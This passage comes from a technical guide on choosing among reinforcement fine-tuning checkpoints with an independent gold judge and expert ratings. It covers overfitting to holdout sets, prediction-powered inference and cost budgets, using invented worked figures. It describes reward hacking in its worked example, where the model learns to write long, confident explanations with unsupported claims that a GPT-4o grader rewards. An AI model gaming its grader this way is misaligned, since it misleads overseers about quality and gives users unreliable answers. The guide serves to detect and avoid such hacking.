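### When to keep the base model

The company should reject every checkpoint if none meets the limits, or if the winner doesn't clearly beat the base model on the confirmation questions. It should also set a minimum gain that would justify a change, since even a real improvement of 0.01 may not be worth the risk of new faults.

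Training may have worked even if the interval includes zero. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08, for example, the company may have too few questions to tell. It can collect more, but it should decide how many before looking at the results again. If it kept adding questions until the result became significant, even a useless checkpoint would eventually pass.

If the gold score falls from the first checkpoint onwards, the company should repair the training grader and run the job again instead of looking for the least bad checkpoint. If the security officer finds that the gold judge accepts many more wrong answers from later checkpoints, the company can't use the scores to choose a checkpoint until it has a better gold signal.

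### How a gold signal wears out

Suppose the gold judge gives lower scores to explanations that cite irrelevant sections of the policy. The company adds a rule against them to the training grader and trains again. The new checkpoints do better, but the gold judge now gives lower scores for vague wording, so the company adds a rule about that too. After several rounds, the training grader rewards much of what the gold judge rewards, including its mistakes, so the gold signal has become part of the optimisation even though it never supplied a reward directly.

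The two graders' scores will probably also move closer together after each revision. This may mean that the training grader has improved, or only that it now shares the gold judge's errors. To tell which, the company needs a measure that wasn't used in the revisions, such as the security officer's blind ratings.

The questions also become a less reliable test with reuse, because each revision may suit the questions that prompted it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how large this effect can be. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half for training and half as a holdout set. They kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, and built a classifier from 500 of them. It was right on more than 63% of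 the holdout examples, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new ones.

The effect is often much weaker in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image benchmarks. Scores were generally lower on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, likewise found little overfitting in a real machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

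A company that revises its grader two or three times and has 300 questions is much closer to these cases than to Dwork and colleagues' experiment, so reusing the questions will probably make them only modestly less reliable. But the image benchmarks compare answers with fixed labels, so they offer little reassurance about a judge whose errors a trained model can learn to trigger. The judge's loss of reliability with repeated use is probably the bigger problem.

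#### Fresh questions, few looks and a reserved test

Using new questions in every round avoids the problems caused by reuse, but guaranteeing accurate scores this way takes many questions. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number needed to be 95% sure that every score is within 0.05 of its true value. Five models chosen in advance can share about 1,060 questions. If each model depends on the previous result and gets its own set, the total is about 5,300. These are worst-case figures, and a company that only wants to rank a few checkpoints can use far fewer.

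Each check against the holdout data can also reveal less. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) goes further and reveals only whether a result passed. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method announces a new best score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so participants can't learn from tiny changes in their scores.

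The company could apply the same idea by having one person keep the gold scores and tell the training team only which checkpoint won. That makes the grader harder to repair, because the team needs to see which answers failed. The team can repair it using a separate set of questions whose results aren't kept from them like those of the selection questions.

The most important precaution is a reserved final test that the company uses once, after the last revision. The test should have new questions and, if possible, a different gold signal. If the gold judge has influenced three versions of the training grader, scoring new questions with the same judge corrects only for luck.

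Reusing old questions is relatively safe in one case. Suppose the company deploys step 100, later trains it further, and wants to know whether the new version is better. Because the company chose step 100 partly for its luck on the old questions, reusing them favors the old version and makes a false upgrade less likely. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that an exact test on the old questions keeps the false-upgrade rate at or below 5%. The test counts the questions that only the new version gets right and those that only the old version gets right, then checks whether the split could be due to chance.

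Reusing old questions saves money because the old version's scores on them already exist. With 256 new gradings, the company can compare the versions on 256 old questions or on 128 new ones. The proof requires right-or-wrong scores and a training plan fixed without using the old results. A company that rewrote its grader after reading those results doesn't meet the second condition and needs new questions. Chen and Li's main experiments didn't show that reuse led to better deployment decisions than a well-calibrated test on new questions.

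### A full selection for the questionnaire model

The company paused the training job every 50 steps and has five checkpoints, plus the base model. Its gold signal is judge B, which it chose after the test with 150 labelled answers. The company writes down this rule before grading anything:

- Consider only checkpoints whose explanations average at most 50 words, with unsupported claims in at most 6% of answers and needless "needs review" labels in at most 10%.
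- Among these, take the earliest one within one standard error of the highest gold score.
- Deploy it only if it beats the base model by at least 0.05 on the confirmation questions and the 95% interval excludes zero.

These are the results on the 300 selection questions, which are independent of one another. To keep the arithmetic simple, *s* is 0.30 for every pair, so each interval is ±0.034. All figures are invented.

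| Version | Training score | Gold score | Proxy-gold gap | Gold score minus base (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.01 | – |
| Step 50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | +0.06 (0.026 to 0.094) |
| Step 100 | 0.74 | **0.66** | 0.08 | **+0.14 (0.106 to 0.174)** |
| Step 150 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.22 | +0.09 (0.056 to 0.124) |
| Step 200 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | +0.03 (−0.004 to 0.064) |
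| Step 250 | **0.93** | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.02 (−0.054 to 0.014) |

The company also records the two halves of the training score and some simple facts about the answers.

| Version | Label mark | GPT-4o's mark | Words per explanation | Reasoning tokens | Unsupported claims | Needless "needs review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 0.48 | 24 | 1,400 | 5% | 10% |
| Step 50 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 27 | 1,450 | 5% | 8% |
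| Step 100 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 31 | 1,500 | 4% | 6% |
| Step 150 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 46 | 900 | 11% | 6% |
| Step 200 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 68 | 600 | 19% | 5% |
| Step 250 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 85 | 550 | 27% | 5% |

#### Reading the warning signs

The clearest sign of trouble is that the training score rises from 0.74 to 0.83 between step 100 and the next checkpoint, while the gold score falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The widening gap between the scores is weaker evidence, because it had already grown from 0.01 to 0.08 by step 100, while the answers were improving.

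In the second table, the label mark and GPT-4o's mark rise together up to step 100. From step 100 to step 250, the label mark rises by only 0.07 while GPT-4o's mark rises by 0.31, so nearly all of the later increase in reward comes from the explanations. Over the same steps, the explanations become almost three times as long, and the share with unsupported claims rises from 4% to 27%. The model has probably learned to write long, confident explanations because GPT-4o gives them high marks even when the policy doesn't support them.

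The number of reasoning tokens the model generates before answering falls sharply between steps 100 and 150. OpenAI describes a drastic change in this number as a sign that the model is changing its behaviour in response to the reward. The change can be harmless, since a model may learn to reach the same answer with less reasoning. But here it coincides with the fall in the gold score, so the company should start by reading the answers from just before and just after the change.

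Unnecessary "needs review" labels become rarer throughout training. If the company had tracked only that column and the label mark, step 250 would have looked like the best checkpoint.

#### The choice and the confirmation

The limits rule out steps 150, 200 and 250 for unsupported claims, and steps 200 and 250 for length as well. Step 100 has the highest gold score of the remaining checkpoints. Step 50 is 0.08 lower, far more than one standard error, so the rule selects step 100. The limits did not change the result, because step 100 also has the highest gold score overall. Selecting the highest training score would have given step 250, with a selection loss of 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16 and no sign of an improvement over the base model.

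Step 100's lead is unlikely to be luck. Step 100 scored 0.05 higher than step 150, the second-best checkpoint, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 0.4% of the time. The five checkpoints make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 5% / 10 = 0.5%, and the difference is still significant.

It is less certain that step 100 meets the 6% limit on unsupported claims. Twelve of its 300 answers (4%) contained one, and the 95% interval for its true rate is about 2% to 7%.

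The company then has step 100 and the base model answer the 300 confirmation questions. Judge B gives step 100 an average score of 0.65 and the base model 0.53. The gain is 0.12, with an interval from 0.086 to 0.154, so it meets both conditions for deployment. The gain on the selection questions was slightly larger, at 0.14, but chance could easily explain the difference. The company should report the 0.12. Of the 300 answers from step 100, 9 contain unsupported claims, and the interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 5.6%, which is now entirely below the limit.

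The security officer reads 60 of step 100's answers, finds no strange habits, and the company deploys it. If step 100 had failed the confirmation, the company should have kept the base model. Trying step 50 on the same 300 confirmation questions would have made them a second selection set, and the company would have needed new questions to check the result.

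## What independent selection costs and when it pays

Independent selection requires generating the checkpoints' answers, grading them and waiting for the results. In the questionnaire example, a model judge can grade every answer for less than $100, while experts would charge about $30,000 for the same work. The budget therefore depends mainly on how many answers the experts read.

### The price of a training run

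OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices RFT on o4-mini at $100 per hour of training time, plus the tokens any model grader uses. OpenAI's fine-tuning price list no longer includes o4-mini, but Liveanu, whose company sells cloud cost-tracking software, gives the same hourly rate for Microsoft in October 2026. Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs in its managed RFT service and directs customers to its Training API, where they can write their own training loops.

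In the log entry from OpenAI, one step took 731 seconds, or $20.32 of training time. GPT-4o read 121,000 tokens and wrote 69,000 to grade the step's 500 or so answers. At Microsoft's list prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the grading cost $1.00. That is about 0.2 cents per answer and less than 5% of the cost of the step.

If the questionnaire run costs as much per step, its 250 steps would cost about $5,080 in training time and $250 in grading. Microsoft caps combined spending on training and grading at $5,000, so it would pause this job around step 234. If the customer resumes the job, no further cost limit applies.

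### Why an expensive judge is affordable for selection

GPT-4o graded the 10,000 or so answers in OpenAI's 20-step job for about $20. Comparing three checkpoints on 300 questions requires grading only 900 answers. A judge that costs ten times as much per answer could grade those for about $18, but would have cost about $200 as the training grader.

An expensive training grader also tends to be slow, and the customer pays $100 an hour while it runs. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade an answer as a model that doesn't reason. GPT-4o took 2.7 seconds per answer in the log. If the service grades 50 answers at a time (an assumed figure), a grader that takes ten times as long adds about four minutes to every step.

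A grader ten times slower and ten times more expensive would add about $2,240 in tokens and $1,680 in training time over the 250 steps of the questionnaire run, raising the bill from $5,330 to about $9,250. The same grader would cost $36 to choose a checkpoint by marking 1,800 answers (five checkpoints and the base model on 300 questions), with no training hardware sitting idle. Experts marking the run's 125,000 answers at ten minutes each and $100 an hour would cost $2.1 million.

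The next table gives current prices for possible judges, assuming that a judge reads 1,500 tokens per mark (enough for the instructions, the security policy and the answer) and writes 1,000. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the newest model, its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The GPT-6.2 Astra price is OpenAI's, and the other two are Microsoft's list prices as Liveanu reports them.

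| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of 1,800 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $23 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | **$94** |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | **$94** |

A judge that reasons at length costs more. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 5,000 tokens per mark, the total would be about $380. Anthropic halves the price of batches that don't need an immediate answer, but the discount hardly matters on bills this small.

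Long rubrics can make grading much more expensive. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged 26 criteria per question. With a separate call for every criterion, three judges would need about 140,000 calls to grade 1,800 answers, which would cost $7,300 at 5.2 cents a call. With their grading prompt, a judge instead gives a verdict on all the criteria in one call, which is much cheaper because it reads the question and answer only once.

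### Answers, waiting and confidentiality

Generating 1,800 answers costs only about $19, or roughly a cent each. This assumes 1,500 input tokens and 2,000 reasoning and output tokens per answer, at o4-mini's list price of $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

Hosting can cost more than generation if the company leaves deployments running. Microsoft charges by the hour for every deployed fine-tuned model, even when nobody uses it. At the $1.70 an hour that Liveanu lists, deploying each checkpoint for an afternoon costs a few dollars, but forgetting to delete five deployments costs about $6,200 a month. The company should delete each deployment once it has collected the checkpoint's answers.

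A model judge can finish grading the checkpoints within a day. Fifty hours of expert reading takes three full-time raters about two days, but it would take the company's own security officer ten weeks at an hour a day. Customers keep getting the old model until the grading is done. Fine-tuned o4-mini deployments on Microsoft's platform can run only until October 2027, so a ten-week wait would use up more than a fifth of the time the new model has left. The wait costs less if training is paused, because OpenAI bills only for time in the training loop.

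Using a judge from another developer may also mean sending confidential data to a second company. The questionnaire company would send its security policy and hundreds of answers, some of which describe weaknesses in its protections. It may need a new contract, a legal review and its customers' permission, any of which could cost more than the judge's tokens.

Keeping the data in one country adds little to the price. Anthropic, for example, charges 10% more to process data only in the United States. It also sells Claude through Microsoft Foundry and AWS, so customers of either can pay for a second developer's judge through their existing cloud bill. They should still check which company processes the data. A company that can't send its data anywhere can run an open-weight judge on its own hardware. Removing names and other details from the answers is a weaker solution, since the judge may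 need those details to check a claim.

### A staged budget

At ten minutes per answer and $100 an hour, having experts rate five checkpoints' answers to 300 questions takes 250 hours and costs $25,000. Including the base model raises the cost to $30,000. The hourly rate is an assumption, and rates vary widely between professions and countries.

A staged evaluation uses the model judge to narrow down the checkpoints and experts to check the result. Judge B first grades all 1,800 answers. The three checkpoints that break the company's limits on length and unsupported claims are eliminated, and steps 50 and 100 become the finalists. Experts then rate the finalists and the base model on 100 of the confirmation questions, for a total of 300 ratings.

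| Plan | Expert ratings | Expert hours | Expert cost | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0 | 0 | $0 | Under $200 |
| Judge, then experts on three versions | 300 | 50 | **$5,000** | Under $200 |
| Experts on five checkpoints | 1,500 | 250 | $25,000 | About $20 |
| Experts on everything | 1,800 | 300 | $30,000 | About $20 |

The staged plan costs about as much as the training run, which is also about what a customer can spend before Microsoft pauses a job. The 20-step job in OpenAI's log cost a little over $400, so the same plan would cost twelve times as much as that training.

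The expert cost depends most on the time per answer. The questionnaire explanations are short, and an officer who knows the policy might need only three minutes for each, which would bring the cost down to $1,500. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour, so comparing two finalists with the base model on 100 such tasks would cost over $20,000.

The budget also leaves out the earlier test of the judges on 150 answers, which took ten minutes each to label and cost $2,500 in total. The company could skip the test and trust judge B, but the low price of a model judge is misleading if nobody has checked that the judge works on late checkpoints.

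The weakness of staging is that experts never see the checkpoints judge B eliminates, so they can't recover the best one if the judge wrongly gives it a low score. Experts could check for this by rating 20 answers from each eliminated checkpoint. That would take another ten hours and cost $1,000, and a sample that small would reveal only large mistakes by the judge.

### Combining a few expert ratings with many model scores

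The experts rate only 100 questions, so their estimate of a difference between two versions is fairly imprecise. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.30, the 95% interval is ±0.059. The judge's scores on the other 200 confirmation questions can narrow that interval.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The idea is to measure the judge's error on the questions that experts have rated, then correct the judge's scores on all the questions. To estimate how much better step 100 is than the base model, the company calculates

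estimate = *E* + *λ* (*J*all − *J*rated)

*E* is the experts' average difference on the questions they rated. *J*rated is the judge's average difference on those same questions, and *J*all is its average difference across all questions. The weight *λ* controls how much the judge's scores count. The original method sets *λ* to 1, and a later version uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. When the experts' and the judge's differences vary by the same amount, the best weight equals the correlation *ρ* between them.

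Suppose the experts find an average gain of 0.08 on their 100 questions. The judge finds 0.10 on those questions and 0.12 on all 300, and *ρ* is 0.7. The estimate is then

0.08 + 0.7 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.094

By the judge's scores, the 100 questions happened to be slightly unfavourable to step 100, so the estimate rises a little. A constant bias in the judge's scores cancels out because it shifts *J*all and *J*rated equally.

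The gain in precision is equivalent to having more expert ratings. If experts rate *n* of the *N* questions and the company uses the best weight,

equivalent number of rated questions = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² (1 − *n*/*N*))

For the company, the experts' 100 questions become as informative as 100 / (1 − 0.49 × 0.667) ≈ 149, and the interval narrows from ±0.059 to ±0.048. Having experts rate 49 more questions for all three versions would have cost $2,450, while the judge's marks on the 300 confirmation questions cost $47. If the company had 3,000 suitable questions for the judge to grade, the experts' 100 would be as informative as about 190, and generating and marking the answers to all 3,000 would cost around $560.

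The method depends on two conditions that are easy to violate:

- The company must choose the expert-rated questions at random, so that the judge's error on them represents its error on the rest.
- Experts must rate answers from every version in the comparison. A correction measured at step 50 does not apply to step 200.

#### The limit on the savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

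An example with right-or-wrong answers shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers, so only half of the 200 answers it rejects are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, 100 expert labels would be worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.44) × 100 ≈ 180. If the judge remains as accurate as the model, this figure approaches 200 as their accuracy approaches 100%, but never exceeds it.

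A much better judge can save far more labels. If its verdicts were right 98% of the time, and its only mistakes were again rejections of acceptable answers, 100 labels would be worth up to 540. But a judge can be more accurate than the model and still save few labels. In the 150-answer test, judge B's verdicts on step 50 were right 85% of the time, while the model's answers were acceptable 60% of the time. The correlation between judge B's verdicts and the officer's was 0.69, so 100 labels would be worth at most about 190.

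A frontier judge is usually more capable in general than a fine-tuned o4-mini, but it may be less accurate on the customer's own task, especially if the training worked. A company that hopes to replace most of its expert ratings with model scores should first measure how well the two correlate on its own answers.

### Other ways to spend the money

The company could instead put the $5,000 into a stronger training grader, a better rubric or more training.

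#### A stronger training grader

Selection can only find the best existing checkpoint, while a stronger training grader can improve every checkpoint. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the choice of training grader mattered more than the choice of checkpoint.

The costs are very different, though. Those runs went through 12,519 medical questions five times. With eight answers per question (an assumed figure), that means about 500,000 marks, which would cost $1,000 at 0.2 cents each, or $10,000 with a grader ten times the price. Using the more expensive grader only to select among a few checkpoints would cost less than $100, so it makes sense to do that first, even for a customer who plans to buy a better training grader later.

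A better grader isn't always much more expensive. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference panel on 90% of medical criteria and 91% of science criteria, well above GPT-4o-mini. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 92%, and GPT-5 about 93%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding a poor grader, and a customer can look for a cheap, accurate one by testing several on the same labelled answers.

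Microsoft recommends starting with GPT-4.1-nano as the grader and reserving GPT-4.1, which costs 20 times as much per token, for production grading or complex rubrics. Starting with the cheaper grader makes sense for testing whether a job runs. In OpenAI's log, however, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1-nano would have saved less than a dollar of the $21 that each step cost. A faster grader might also save some training time, but customers may have to repeat the full run if they train with the cheaper grader throughout.

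#### A better rubric

A more accurate grader won't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. During the medical run graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that reward including something, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Even in the science run with the same grader, where quality held up best, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions.

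The cost of repairing rubrics depends on how many there are. The questionnaire company has one set of instructions for its judge, and its officer could add a penalty for unsupported claims in an hour. A company with a separate rubric for each of 500 questions, spending ten minutes on each, would need about 83 hours, or $8,300. It could start by adding one general penalty to all of them. The expert ratings from the second stage also help with repairs, because they show which faults the rubric misses.

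#### More training

Another $5,000 buys about 50 hours of training, which helps only if the answers are still improving. A gold score can show when they have stopped improving. If the company had paused the job at step 150 and used judge B to grade the three checkpoints and the base model, it would have spent about $60 and found that the gold score had fallen by 0.05. Stopping there would have saved the $2,130 spent on the last 100 steps.

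One lower score can be due to chance, and stopping too early could mean missing a better checkpoint. The company can leave the job paused and have the judge grade more questions before deciding whether to resume.

### When independent selection is worth the cost

The value of independent selection depends on how often the training score would lead to a bad choice and how much harm that choice would do. To use invented figures, suppose the company answers 10,000 questions a year, and deploying step 250 instead of step 100 would produce 16 more unacceptable answers per 100, or 1,600 more a year. Suppose also that the chance of this mistake is 30% with the training score, 5% with judge B and close to zero with the experts added.

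On average, using judge B then avoids 25% of the 1,600 bad answers, or 400 a year. Adding the experts avoids another 80.

| Cost of one bad answer | Yearly saving from judge B | Further saving from experts |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,000 | $400 |
| $50 | **$20,000** | $4,000 |
| $500 | **$200,000** | **$40,000** |

The judge costs less than $200 in tokens, or about $2,700 with the 150-answer test. At $5 per bad answer, the company should use the judge, but the test doesn't quite recover its cost within a year. At $50, the judge and the test clearly pay for themselves, but the $5,000 expert stage doesn't quite recover its cost. At $500, the company should use all three. The table is useful only if the company can estimate the cost of a bad answer, which is difficult when the harm is a lost customer or a patient who follows bad advice.

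Independent selection adds little when the training grader is an exact check that the model can't easily exploit, such as comparing a calculated total with the known answer. Such a grader has few errors for the model to learn to exploit, so scoring checkpoints with it on held-out questions is enough to choose between them. Exact checks can still be exploitable, as the train puzzles showed, so the company should read some of the high-scoring answers before relying on one.

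Short runs also carry less risk. In Wang and colleagues' biased-judge experiments, hacking began no earlier than step 68, so a 20-step job may well end before hacking starts. But step size varies between services, and a model that already exploits the grader before training can start doing so more often within a few steps. If the job is short and mistakes are cheap to correct, the company can just compare the last checkpoint with the base model, which costs about $30 with Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge.

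Spending more on independent selection is most justified when a model judge has graded open-ended answers over a long training run and users can't easily recognise a bad answer. The company then can't rely on complaints to learn that it deployed the wrong checkpoint.
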